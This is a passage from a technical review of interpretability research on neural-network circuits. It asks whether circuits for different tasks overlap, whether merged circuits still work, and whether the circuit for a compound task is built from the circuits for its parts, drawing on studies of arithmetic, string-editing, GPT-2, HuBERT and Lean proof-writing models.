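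The same components can be connected differently for different tasks, so edges may be more task-specific than nodes. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) used EAP-IG to find circuits of edges for ten tasks in five models. The tasks were chosen to separate the operation a model has to perform from the form of its input. One task gives "2 * 1 + 3" and asks for the result, a second poses the same problem in words, and a third gives the symbols but only asks the model to spell them out.

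The circuits for calculating with digits and with words were relatively similar, but those for calculating an expression and for spelling it out were not. The researchers also ran each circuit on the other tasks, resample-ablating all edges outside it. Arithmetic circuits generally did poorly on grammar and word meaning, and vice versa.

The most demanding comparison was between the circuit that finds the operation to do first in an expression such as "6 + 2 * 5" and the circuit that finds the most deeply nested phrase in a sentence. Linguists have long noted that arithmetic expressions and sentences have similar structures. But neither circuit could do the other's task well, so the comparison gave no evidence of a general circuit for nested structure.

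These results show that circuits between whole components can be specific to a task, though circuit size affects how well they transfer to other tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the spelling circuit could also do arithmetic reasonably well when it contained a fixed 2.5% of the edges. In Qwen3-8B, spelling circuits transferred less when each contained only enough edges to reach a faithfulness of 0.85, which suggests that the larger circuits included edges that spelling did not need.

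Kisako and colleagues also warn that low overlap does not show that two circuits are independent, because a few shared edges may account for much of the effect. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* similarly found that circuits for different grammatical tasks overlapped little but performed one another's tasks better than the overlap suggested.

### Is reuse how models generalise?

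Li and Subramani reply to their own criticism by arguing that low specificity is a fault only if each task ought to have a separate circuit. Training may instead favour operations that work in many contexts, such as finding a relevant word and copying it. If so, the shared core would be worth studying in its own right and might help explain how models handle new tasks.

The best support for this comes from arithmetic. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy fell from 87.4% with digits to 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. For each format, they selected the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest scores. The overlap with the neurons for digits followed the same order, averaging 0.145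 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian.

Models with more overlap between digits and English were also more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. A generally stronger model might have both more overlap and higher accuracy, so this alone is weak evidence. But within a model, correct answers to individual problems also tended to depend more on the digit neurons than wrong ones did. The answer was almost always wrong when those neurons had little influence, and more likely, though not certain, to be right when they had a lot.

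Even a small overlap can therefore matter if it includes the right neurons. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), the overlap between circuits for arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems was highest for fairly small circuits and fell as lower-ranked neurons were added. This suggests that the formats share a small core of arithmetic neurons, while the other neurons depend on the format. Measuring overlap across the top 10% of neurons could easily miss such a core.

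Attention heads seem to show a similar pattern. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that two ways of prompting for the same task shared 73% of one important type of head, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. The shared heads also produced the same outputs under both prompting styles, which is better evidence of a common function than their presence in both circuits. By contrast, de Varda and colleagues say that their method cannot identify what the shared neurons compute.

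### The same function in different parts

Conversely, circuits can share few parts but have similar functions. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) studied three models that accept both images and text. It used an image version and a text version of each of five tasks, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. Each circuit was the smallest set of attention heads and single MLP neurons, at particular positions in the prompt, that reached 80% faithfulness.

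Larger circuits overlap more by chance, so the researchers corrected for this:

corrected overlap = (overlap − overlap of random circuits) / (1 − overlap of random circuits)

A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means identical circuits. On average, the image and text circuits shared only 18% of their units. The researchers then divided each circuit into the part that processes the image or list, the part that processes the question, and the part that produces the answer at the last token. They swapped one part at a time between the two circuits and measured how well the resulting circuits still worked.

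| Part of the circuit | Average corrected overlap | After an exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Image or list | About 0% | No better than random units |
| Question | 12% | Faithfulness stays high |
| Answer | 38% | Faithfulness stays high |

The question parts share few units but are nearly interchangeable, so counting shared units alone would have missed their similarity. Nikankin and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, with different units doing similar work. The search may also have returned different circuits for one mechanism, as in other cases. Repeating the search within a single format would help distinguish these explanations.

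Exchanging parts between circuits comes closer to testing whether they merge than counting overlap does, because a part found on one task has to work with parts found on another. The exchange worked here under favourable conditions, since the question is worded identically in both versions. The parts that handle the image and the list receive very different inputs and could not be exchanged.

The researchers used this difference to improve the models. An image's representation gradually becomes more like that of the matching text as it passes through the layers, but too late for the question part to make full use of it. Copying the image's later activations back into earlier layers raised accuracy on image tasks by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about a third of the gap to text. Doing the same with text prompts usually helped less, so the extra computation alone probably does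 not explain the gain.

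## What happens when circuits are merged?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that merges circuits of sparse features. Existing experiments merge circuits made of neuron activations, edges between whole components, or single weights, so they give only indirect evidence about feature circuits.

Two studies of SAE features come close to testing merged circuits. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) examined circuits for tasks that a model infers from examples in its prompt, such as translation. Circuits of 500 nodes reached an average faithfulness of 0.6. Ablating a circuit mostly harmed its own task, except when two tasks were closely related. The circuits therefore seem fairly separate, but ablating them one at a time cannot show whether two would work together with the rest of the model switched off. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder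 Representations* (2026) kept or removed chosen sets of features on each prompt and tested whether their separate effects added up to their joint effect. The rest of the activation stayed the same, so this tested joint interventions, not a merged circuit running alone.

Merges of neuron circuits are probably the best available guide to how feature circuits behave when merged, since Li and Subramani found that the two kinds of circuit scored similarly in Gemma 2 2B. But circuits that score similarly on their own may not give similar results after a merge.

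### Ten string operations in one small model

Mondorf and colleagues trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten string operations. It has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. Six operations change a single string, for instance by reversing it or moving its first symbol to the end ("shift"). The other four take two strings and either join them or delete one. The full model's accuracy was at least 94% on the single-string operations and 83% to 99.9% on the two-string operations.

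The nodes in this study are the coordinates of each attention and MLP block's output. As with DiscoGP, the search learns a mask, which here keeps some coordinates (1) and replaces the others with their averages (0). It gives each coordinate i a trainable score sᵢ and minimises

L = L_match + λ Σᵢ σ(βsᵢ)

The first term measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's, and the second penalises large circuits. As training goes on, β grows and pushes each σ(βsᵢ) towards 0 or 1.

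Unlike DiscoGP, this method draws no random numbers to set the mask. Five searches for one operation with different random seeds returned the same circuit, so these merges depend less on randomness in the search than merges of sheaves would. The circuits still depend on the type of ablation, since zero and mean ablation often selected different coordinates.

For most pairs of operations, the circuits had an intersection over union of 0.20 to 0.30. The circuits for reversing, shifting, and swapping the first and last symbols overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42. Larger circuits overlap more by chance. The repeat circuit kept about 20% of the coordinates, and two random circuits of that size would have an overlap of 0.11. The largest circuit, for joining two strings in reverse order, kept 39%, and two random circuits of that size would have an overlap of 0.24. Chance therefore doesn't explain most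 of the overlap among the smaller circuits, but it would explain an overlap of 0.25 between two large ones.

### The order of a merge matters

Mondorf and colleagues set each coordinate outside a union to its average on the first circuit's task. Suppose a coordinate outside both circuits averages 0.8 on reversal and −0.3 on repetition. It stays at 0.8 on every input if the reverse circuit comes first, and at −0.3 if the repeat circuit does. The order of the circuits can therefore change how the union behaves, even though its nodes are the same.

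These averages are not neutral, because they come only from examples of one operation. They may pass a signal for reversal to later layers even when the input asks for something else. The copy circuit's results are consistent with this explanation. When the input asked for a swap, the circuit's faithfulness was 0.64 over the whole output but only 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different symbols, which means it kept copying. However, the circuit may also lack the nodes for swapping.

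The union of the repeat and reverse circuits reached 78% on echo and 80% on copying. On copying, the repeat circuit alone reached 90% and the reverse circuit alone 0%. The union of the swap and reverse circuits did badly on reversal, at 45%, but reached 33% on shift, which neither circuit could do well alone.

The study's appendix gives three more unions. The last column shows the operation that gained most over the better of the two separate circuits.

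| Union (first circuit + second) | First task, alone → merged (%) | Second task, alone → merged (%) | Largest gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap + repeat | 94 → 84 | 86 → 0 | Reverse, 27 → 56 |
| Shift + echo | 95 → 56 | 93 → 46 | Copy, 83 → 94 |
| Reverse + echo | 96 → 80 | 93 → 6 | Swap, 8 → 27 |

All three unions lost accuracy on both of their original tasks, and two lost all or nearly all of their accuracy on the second. All three fail the weak form of the merge test, even though each improved at something else.

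In each of the three, performance fell more on the second task than on the first. We would expect this if the first task's averages pull the network towards that task. Merging the same pairs in the opposite order would test this explanation. The order makes no difference with zero ablation, since every missing coordinate becomes zero. Zero is also a more natural value for SAE features than for neurons, because most features are inactive on any given input. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* uses zero ablation for this reason, and a merge test on features could do the same to avoid the asymmetry.

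### Would random nodes do as well?

The full model gets 99.9% on echo, so the union of the repeat and reverse circuits restores an ability the model already had. Other additions to the repeat circuit might restore it too. The obvious control is to add as many random coordinates to the repeat circuit as the reverse circuit adds, then test the result on echo. Mondorf and colleagues report no such control in the main text or appendix.

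The random coordinates would also have to come from the blocks that the circuits use. In the decoder, the single-string circuits keep few coordinates outside the attention heads that read the encoder's output. Sampling evenly from the whole model would mostly add nodes where neither circuit has any, which would make the control too easy to beat.

Some evidence suggests that size alone helps. The largest circuit, with 39% of the coordinates, did well on all four operations on two strings, although the search had selected it for only one of them. But size cannot explain all the results, because the union of the swap and repeat circuits contains the whole repeat circuit and yet can no longer repeat a string.

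Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the second circuit moves the first circuit's activations into a region where the model performs a third operation. This would explain both the gains and the losses, but they did not test the idea, and it doesn't predict which operation will appear. Without the random control, the 78% on echo is weak evidence that repetition and reversal are building blocks of echo.

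Mondorf and colleagues ran all the merges on the trained model. They also used four models built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a hand-written program into the weights of a transformer, but only to check their search method, which recovered every neuron of the known circuits. Two later papers, *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* and *CircuitTree*, wrongly state that the study's experiments were limited to toy Tracr models. The trained model is small and its data artificial, so the results may not carry over to ordinary language models.

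### Merging grammar circuits in GPT-2

In *Sheaf Discovery*, Yu, Niu and colleagues merged circuits from the language model GPT-2 small. They used DiscoGP to find sheaves for six grammatical tasks. Each sheaf specifies which edges between components and which individual weights inside those components to keep. The sheaves kept 0.2–1.6% of the weights and 1.7–6.2% of the edges, and set everything else to zero.

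Two of the tasks require choosing the right pronoun, such as "herself" instead of "himself" after "Katherine can't help", or "herself" instead of "themselves" after "Susan revealed". The other four require a noun to agree in number with a preceding word such as "this", as in "this sketch" instead of "this sketches". These four differ only in whether the noun has an irregular plural and whether an adjective comes before it.

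The researchers merged every pair of sheaves by taking the union of their masks, then tested each union on both tasks, which gave 30 scores. Average accuracy fell from 96.8% for the separate sheaves to 93.3% for the unions. The worst result was on pronoun number, where accuracy fell from 100% to 80.3% after a merge with the sheaf for irregular nouns. Some scores rose. Accuracy on regular nouns, for example, went from 94.7% to 99.7% after a merge with the sheaf for pronoun gender.

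These unions come much closer to passing the weak form of the merge test than those in the string model, but the test is easier. The model only has to score the right word above one alternative, so guessing gives 50%, while a string operation counts as correct only if every symbol is right. Four of the tasks are also nearly the same. A sheaf for regular nouns may already handle irregular ones, in which case merging the two sheaves proves little. The study does not report how each sheaf alone performs on the other tasks, so it is unclear how much of the result this overlap explains.

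The study tested unions only for the six grammatical tasks, although it also found sheaves for indirect object identification and factual recall. Merging less similar tasks would have been more informative. The study also had no control with random edges and weights. Chen and colleagues found that one task can have many sheaves with little overlap, so each score describes only one of many possible merges.

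### Unions in image recognition and arithmetic

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) merged circuits of edges in models that classify images. They searched for a separate circuit for each kind of object, such as a corgi or a revolver. They used software to make a second version of every photograph, with the object removed and the gap filled with plausible background. A search modelled on ACDC then kept the edges that the model needed to recognise the object and gave the deleted edges their values from the second version. In one model, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges were almost perfectly accurate.

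The union of two such circuits could tell the two kinds of object apart without further training. This goes a little beyond the weak form of the merge test, because the search covered each object separately, while the union has to distinguish between them. Żukowska and colleagues conclude that the model's mechanisms for different objects are separable. However, the missing edges carry information from an image with the same background, so the union still receives a lot of ordinary activity from the rest of the model. It might fail if those edges carried zeros, as they do in the GPT-2 experiment.

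A union can also be useful for comparison, without being run as a circuit. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) merged the edge circuit for addition and subtraction with the one for multiplication and division, then compared the union with the circuit for two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. The union and the two-step circuit shared 69 of their 100 most important edges, while the two single-step circuits shared 51. Because the second comparison is between single-step tasks, it doesn't show whether the union resembles the two-step circuit any more than the addition and subtraction circuit alone does.

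The researchers then used the union to choose which five layers would get more trainable parameters when they trained the model further on two-step problems. Accuracy was 65.5% with these layers, 67.2% with layers chosen using the two-step circuit, and 62.3% with layers chosen at random. The union therefore contains some information about where to change the model. But the researchers never ran the union alone, so the experiment does not test the merged circuit directly and gives little support to their conclusion that combined circuits effectively represent the circuit for the compound task.

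### Merging 39 circuits in a speech model

*CircuitTree* describes by far the largest merge. Wei, Dunbar and Penn studied HuBERT, a transformer that turns recorded speech into vectors, using 10,329 recordings of English syllables with one consonant and one vowel. With DiscoGP, they found 39 circuits, one for each of 15 vowel and 24 consonant phonemes (speech sounds). Each circuit has its own mask over HuBERT's weights and edges and detects whether a syllable contains its phoneme.

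The first experiments merged pairs of vowel circuits. The merged system outputs the vowel whose score exceeds its own threshold by more, or "other" if neither score exceeds its threshold. In general, plain unions of the masks did much worse on vowel pairs than separate circuits.

Wei and colleagues give two reasons. The first is density domination. Some circuits keep only 2–3% of the weights and others keep 15–20%, so most of the weights in a union come from the denser circuit, and the union behaves like that circuit. The second is interference between the masks. A weight or edge that one circuit needs may harm the other, even if both are equally dense.

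To deal with density domination, they rescale the masks. Let dᵢ(k) be the share of entries that circuit i keeps in weight or edge matrix k. The scale factor for circuit i is

scaleᵢ(k) = t(k) / dᵢ(k)

t(k) = (d₁(k) × d₂(k) × … × d_N(k))^(1/N)

where N is the number of circuits and t(k) is the geometric mean of their densities. The method limits the factor to between 0.05 and 5. If one circuit keeps 2% of a matrix and the other 18%, the geometric mean is 6%. The factors are 3 for the sparse circuit and 1/3 for the dense one, which gives the two circuits more equal influence. But it also multiplies HuBERT's weights by numbers that are not part of the original model. A merge that works only after rescaling is weaker evidence that the original model contains parts that fit together.

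To limit interference, the method goes through the matrices in the order the model uses them and tries replacing each matrix's separate masks with their union. It accepts the change only if every phoneme's F1 score stays within 0.02 of its value without merging. Otherwise, the circuits keep their separate masks for that matrix. F1 combines the share of a phoneme's occurrences that a circuit finds with the share of the circuit's detections that are correct. With both changes, merged pairs performed about as well as separate circuits.

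Much of this success follows from the procedure, which rejects any merge that does noticeable damage. The result shows that the circuits can share many matrices, but not that their complete union works. The method also runs HuBERT separately for each phoneme, using that phoneme's private masks wherever sharing failed, so activity from one phoneme's private masks can't disturb another phoneme's run. In the merge test, by contrast, the nodes of both circuits are active in a single run.

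### Choosing what to merge first

All 15 vowels can be merged in different orders. The simplest schedule adds one circuit at a time to a growing group. A balanced schedule merges single circuits into pairs, pairs into fours, and so on. Every step has to recheck all the circuits involved, so adding them one at a time takes many more runs of the model. For 16 circuits, it takes 2 + 3 + … + 16 = 135 runs per matrix, while the balanced schedule takes 16 runs in each of four rounds, or 64.

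The method records successful merges in a tree, which gives the paper its name. If two vowels can share a matrix but adding two more lowers one of the scores too far, only the larger merge fails, and the first two keep their shared mask. Without this record, one incompatible vowel could undo all earlier sharing of that matrix.

| How the vowel circuits were merged | Accuracy on 15 vowels (%) |
|---|---|
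| Not merged | 82.3 |
| One at a time | 77.9 |
| Balanced | 81.8 |
| Most compatible circuits first | 82.2 |

The balanced schedule lost half a point, while adding circuits one at a time lost 4.4 points. Choosing the most compatible circuits first did only slightly better than the balanced schedule, and it can take as many runs as adding circuits one at a time.

*CircuitTree* also gives 86.4% for the full HuBERT model, which makes the full model look better than any of these circuits. That figure seems to be a score on training data, because it matches the training accuracy that Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) report in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* for the full model with a trained classifier on top. The full model reached only 79.8% on test data, so even the merged circuits from the balanced schedule probably do slightly better than it does.

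### Can the merged circuits do something new?

The final experiment tested transcription of whole syllables. A separate circuit, the gate, first determines whether the consonant or the vowel leads. The merged vowel circuits then select a vowel, and the merged consonant circuits select a consonant. Ordinary code puts the two into a fixed template in the gate's order. This system transcribed 64.8% of syllables correctly, compared with 66.0% when none of the phoneme circuits were merged.

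Merging did not create the transcription capability that *CircuitTree* reports, although none of the 39 circuits had it alone. The gate and the template combine the circuits' answers, so the unmerged circuits can do the same task, and they do it slightly better. The vowel circuits pass nothing to the consonant circuits, and neither group needs information about whole syllables. If errors on vowels and consonants are independent, a vowel accuracy of 82.3% and an accuracy of about 80% on everything else would be enough to give the 66.0%. The experiment is therefore a large version of the weak merge test, which the merged circuits pass with a loss of only 1.2 points.

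In the claim that the merged system shares 99.5% of its circuit components, a component is a whole matrix of weights or edges, and it counts as shared if at least some of the phonemes share it. Only 30.3% of the matrices are shared by all the phonemes. Sharing a matrix means that the circuits can tolerate the union of their masks, but their original masks need not have had the same entries. In the vowel experiment, merging reduced the overall density only from 1.13% to 1.10%, so it removed little duplication.

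It is also unclear how much these circuits reveal about what HuBERT learned. In an earlier study, Wei and colleagues ran the same kind of search on an untrained HuBERT with random weights. Circuits from this random network identified 77.3% of vowels on test data, compared with 89.2% for circuits from the trained model. For consonants, the figures were 57.4% and 79.4%. Wei and colleagues reasonably take the gap as evidence that the search uses something the model learned. But the random network's 77.3% is far above the roughly 7% expected from guessing among 15 vowels, so the search must build much of the classifier itself by choosing which weights to keep.

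The circuits from the trained model also beat the full model by over nine points on vowels, so the search does more than isolate an existing mechanism. *CircuitTree* has no control that merges circuits from a random network. If those merged with as little loss, the result would reflect the flexibility of the masks rather than a modular structure that HuBERT learned in training.

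## Is the circuit for a compound task made of the circuits for its parts?

The containment test is whether the circuit for a compound task includes the circuits for its parts. Researchers studied a version of this question before sparse feature circuits existed. The evidence so far comes from weights, neurons and attention heads, so, like the evidence from merging, it is only indirect evidence about features.

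### Separate parts and reused parts

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, say that a network with useful parts should use different weights for different functions (specialisation) and the same weights each time it performs the same function (reuse). To look for both properties, they froze a trained network and learned a mask that kept only the weights needed for one function. They used the same kind of random 0-or-1 mask as DiscoGP.

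To test for specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, depending on an extra input. The masks for the two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in between, which suggests some specialisation. A simple feedforward network with only its addition weights tended to add even when the extra input was set to multiplication.

To test for reuse, they trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each. One adder would be enough for both. But when the researchers removed the weights needed for the first sum, the feedforward network still got 94% of the second sums right, compared with 20% of the first. An LSTM, a type of network that works through its input in steps, got 100% of the second sums right and 2% of the first. Both networks had learned addition twice. The LSTM did so even when it received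 one pair of numbers at a time and could easily have used the same weights for each.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is routing. To use one adder for both pairs of numbers, a network has to bring each pair to it in the same format and send each result to the right place. This is hard to learn in a standard network because the weights that move information also transform it.

They found a similar lack of reuse in language tasks. In the SCAN dataset, the network has to translate commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". They trained networks on all kinds of commands, then learned a mask using examples that included "jump" alone and other verbs with "twice", but no combinations with "jump". If the network had a general procedure for "twice", the remaining weights should still handle "jump twice", but accuracy on the missing combinations dropped sharply. In the LSTM,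 the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for "JUMP".

This suggests that the network used some weights only for particular combinations. However, the search also favors small masks, so it may have removed part of a general procedure because a shortcut was enough for the examples used.

### Looking for the parts inside a compound rule

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, trained networks only on compound tasks and then looked for circuits that handle the parts. In one task, the network had to find the odd one out of four images. In three of them, one shape was inside another and touching it. The fourth broke this rule. A network could solve the task by checking "inside" and "touching" separately, or by learning to recognise only the combination.

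The researchers looked for the part of the network responsible for "inside" by learning a mask on a version of the task in which touching did not matter. They then returned to the original rule and compared examples where the odd image failed only the "inside" condition with examples where it failed only the "touching" condition. If the network checks the conditions separately, the part the mask selected should do better on the first kind, and the network without that part should do better on the second.

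Most of the image networks and small language models the researchers tested showed this pattern to some degree. The language tasks used rules about grammatical number, such as the rule that a singular subject takes a singular verb. In one image network that combined "touching" with the number of shapes, the part for touching was small and separate, but the part for the number of shapes was spread more widely. The researchers also repeated the search on networks with random weights. Three results, including the one for the number of shapes, did not differ significantly from this control, but the others did.

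Pretraining made the parts more reliably separate in language models but not in image networks. Lepori and colleagues looked for two different functions within one task and did not test whether the network used either function elsewhere. Their results do not contradict the earlier study, because a network can have separate parts without reusing them.

### Training models with few weights

In an ordinary network, nearly every neuron is connected to thousands of others, which makes parts hard to isolate. Weight-sparse training removes most of these connections while the model learns. After each training step, the software keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually keeps fewer.

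In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used this method at OpenAI to train models on Python code. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers then searched for the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right kind of quotation mark to close a string. Each circuit's nodes were individual neurons and single channels of the attention heads and the residual stream. The search replaced all nodes outside the circuit with their average values.

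On these tasks, circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits with the same accuracy in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The four main nodes have 41 connections to the rest of the model, but this circuit uses only nine of them. If it were merged with another circuit, the combined circuit could use some of the other 32.

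A larger circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the text so far, and treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The prediction was right, and long lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability.

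Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things. The experiments examined one behaviour at a time, so they do not show whether small circuits are also parts of larger ones.

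### Five related rules in one network

*Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) studies a network trained on several tasks, one of which combines others. The network takes two seven-bit binary numbers, a and b, and computes a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), each with its own output units. It has three hidden layers of 300 neurons. Training penalises the total size of the weights, which pushes many of them towards zero without fixing in advance how many.

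To find the weights for a rule, the researchers set each weight to zero in turn and measured how much that rule's output changed. In each matrix, they kept the quarter of the weights with the largest effects, leaving out any with practically no effect. Keeping only one rule's weights preserved most of the network's accuracy on that rule but lowered its accuracy on the others.

The researchers then kept the union of the weights for two, three, four or all five rules. The unions still worked on the rules they included and did worse on those they left out, so they pass the weak form of the merge test. The researchers saw the same pattern in a tiny transformer.

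However, the test is easier here than for most circuits. The intact network computes all five rules on every input, so training has already forced the circuits to work side by side, whereas a model that reverses or repeats strings does only one of these at a time. The test is also easier because it scores individual output bits, and guessing gets at least half of them right.

The researchers measured specialisation with a score based on how each weight's importance is divided among the rules. If p₁ to p₅ are the five rules' shares, the score for one weight is

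z = (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₅² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

A weight that matters for only one rule scores 1, and one that matters equally for all five scores 0. A weight that matters equally for only two rules scores (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.8, or about 0.38. The researchers averaged these scores over the weights in a layer, giving more influence to the more important weights.

By the end of training, the last hidden layer reached a median score of 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a strong penalty. The first layer remained much less specialised. This resembles a set of circuits that share their early steps and have separate final steps, so they would overlap substantially.

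Shi, Ouyang and Qian also rebuilt the compound rule from simpler ones. They ran the network with only its addition weights, rounded the resulting bits to 0 or 1, then fed them back in with a, using only the multiplication weights, to get (a + b) × a. A second version computed a² and ab separately, then added them. With strong penalties, both versions matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on a(a + b) without further training.

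The parts can therefore work in new arrangements, but the researchers did the routing that Csordás and colleagues consider difficult. In the original network, the finished sum appears only at the output and cannot return from there to the multiplication weights. The network must therefore compute a(a + b) differently, so this result gives little evidence about whether its compound circuit contains the simple ones. The rebuilding also worked without any penalty, but the parts were much larger.

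### Proofs that use one rule or several

Sheng and Fu tested containment more directly with their proof-writing transformers. The proofs are in Lean, a language that a computer can check. The input lists what the model may assume and what it has to prove. In a simple AND task, it has a proof h_p of p, a proof h_q of q and an irrelevant proof of d, and the goal is "p and q". The right answer is

exact And.intro h_p h_q

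where And.intro is the rule that joins two proofs into a proof of "p and q". In the compound AND-OR task, the assumptions are the same but the goal is "(p and q) or r". There is no proof of r, so the model has to prove the left side:

exact Or.inl (And.intro h_p h_q)

The new part, Or.inl, is the rule for proving an "or" statement by proving its left side. There were four simple tasks and five compound ones. Names and irrelevant assumptions varied between examples, so the model could not succeed by memorising whole answers.

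The researchers used learned masks to find a circuit of neurons and attention channels for every task. They then counted the bridge nodes, which are in none of the circuits for the parts:

bridge fraction = (number of bridge nodes) / (number of nodes in the compound circuit)

Suppose the AND-OR circuit has 100 nodes. Of these, 50 are also in the AND circuit, 40 are also in the OR circuit, and 20 are in both. Then 50 + 40 − 20 = 70 nodes are in at least one of the two smaller circuits. The other 30 are bridge nodes, so the bridge fraction is 0.3.

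All the models received a final round of reinforcement learning on compound tasks only. Before that, one group trained on a curriculum that began with simple tasks and gradually added compound ones, while the others trained on only simple tasks or only compound tasks. There were two training sets, one with moderate variation in format and one with more. The table gives averages over five levels of weight sparsity and three training runs.

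| Earlier training | Variation in format | Gain on compound tasks (points) | Share of all nodes in compound circuits (%) | Bridge fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | Moderate | 24.6 | 51 | 0.343 |
| Curriculum | Extensive | 31.3 | 67 | 0.161 |
| Simple tasks only | Moderate | At most 4.3 | 77 | 0.054 |
| Simple tasks only | Extensive | At most 5.6 | 78 | 0.023 |
| Compound tasks only | Moderate | 14.2 | 72 | 0.021 |
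| Compound tasks only | Extensive | 18.1 | 71 | 0.028 |

The two groups that improved most also had the largest bridge fractions, which might mean that the models learned compound proofs by adding new nodes to connect existing parts. But the association depends on only those two groups, as Sheng and Fu point out, and the one that improved more had the smaller bridge fraction. Models trained only on compound tasks also improved more than those trained only on simple ones, but they did not have more bridge nodes on average.

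The size of the circuits may explain much of the difference. If the circuits for a compound task's two parts each contain a random 77% of the model's nodes, together they miss about 5% of the nodes (0.23 × 0.23), so a random compound circuit would have a bridge fraction of about 0.05. If each circuit instead contains 51% of the nodes, the expected fraction is about 0.24. This assumes that the simple circuits are as large as the compound ones, which may be wrong. Even so, the curriculum models' fractions are less remarkable than they seem when compared with 0.05.

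### What happens without the bridge nodes

Ablation gives better evidence because it tests whether the model needs the bridge nodes. Sheng and Fu replaced the bridge nodes' activations with averages in a model that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero and had gone through reinforcement learning. They scored the answers one token at a time, always giving the model the correct earlier tokens.

| Goal of the compound task | Bridge nodes removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
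|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or r | 3,726 | 1.000 | 0.930 |
| (p or q) and r | 3,080 | 0.995 | 0.940 |
| (p and q) or (r and s) | 20,415 | 0.990 | 0.460 |
| (p and q) and r | 6,675 | 0.995 | 0.405 |
| (p or q) or r | 20,509 | 0.975 | 0.295 |

Accuracy on the corresponding simple tasks stayed between 0.995 and 1.000, so the bridge nodes matter for compound proofs but hardly at all for simple ones. Two of the three tasks with large losses use the same rule twice, so the nodes may be more involved in nesting one step inside another than in combining different rules.

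The result is much less consistent in other models. The researchers repeated the experiment on a sparse model without reinforcement learning and on two ordinary models, one with reinforcement learning and one without. In nine of these 15 cases, removing the bridge nodes lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. In one ordinary model, removing nearly 54,000 of them left accuracy on "(p and q) or r" unchanged at 0.535. Apparently, many bridge nodes are in the circuit only because the search failed to remove them. But accuracy on "(p and q) and r" fell from 0.995 to zero in both models without reinforcement learning.

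Bridge sets differ greatly in size, so Sheng and Fu also compared equal numbers of bridge and other nodes from the same layers, with similar scores in the search. In the sparse model with reinforcement learning, removing the bridge nodes left accuracy on compound tasks at 0.79 or higher and barely affected simple tasks. Removing the other nodes reduced compound accuracy to less than 0.09 and ruined performance on most of the simple tasks. The other nodes are thus far more important overall, but their importance isn't specific to compound tasks.

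To compare how selective the bridge nodes and the other nodes were, the researchers subtracted the average accuracy loss on the simple tasks from the loss on the compound task. By this measure, the bridge nodes were 12 to 17 points more selective for three tasks, about equally selective for one, and 11 points less selective for "(p or q) and r", because removing the other nodes eliminated all ability on that compound task but only some on the simple tasks. When losses are this large, the measure depends heavily on how much further accuracy on the simple tasks can fall.

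### Can the simple circuits do the compound task alone?

Sheng and Fu also ablated everything outside the union of the circuits for a compound task's parts. This is the strong form of the merge test, though they used it mainly as a control. The union preserved 93% of the correct predictions on compound tasks in the ordinary models and 92% in the sparse ones. Random node sets of the same size from the same layers preserved only 30% and 33%. The string-editing unions had no such control, so this result is stronger evidence that merged circuits can do something new.

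But unions of circuits for the wrong simple tasks still preserved 77% and 72%. Much of what the circuits contribute must therefore be common to all the proof tasks, such as reading the input and writing an answer in the right format. Using the right parts adds only 15 to 20 percentage points.

The union's success is also hard to reconcile with the ablation results. The union contains no bridge nodes, yet it seems to do better than the sparse model with only those nodes removed, whose accuracy averages 0.61 over the five tasks. The comparison is not exact, since the union's result averages three training runs and the ablation result comes from one. Nodes outside all the circuits may disturb the answer unless the bridge nodes counteract them. In that case, removing only the bridge nodes would do more harm than removing the outside nodes as well.

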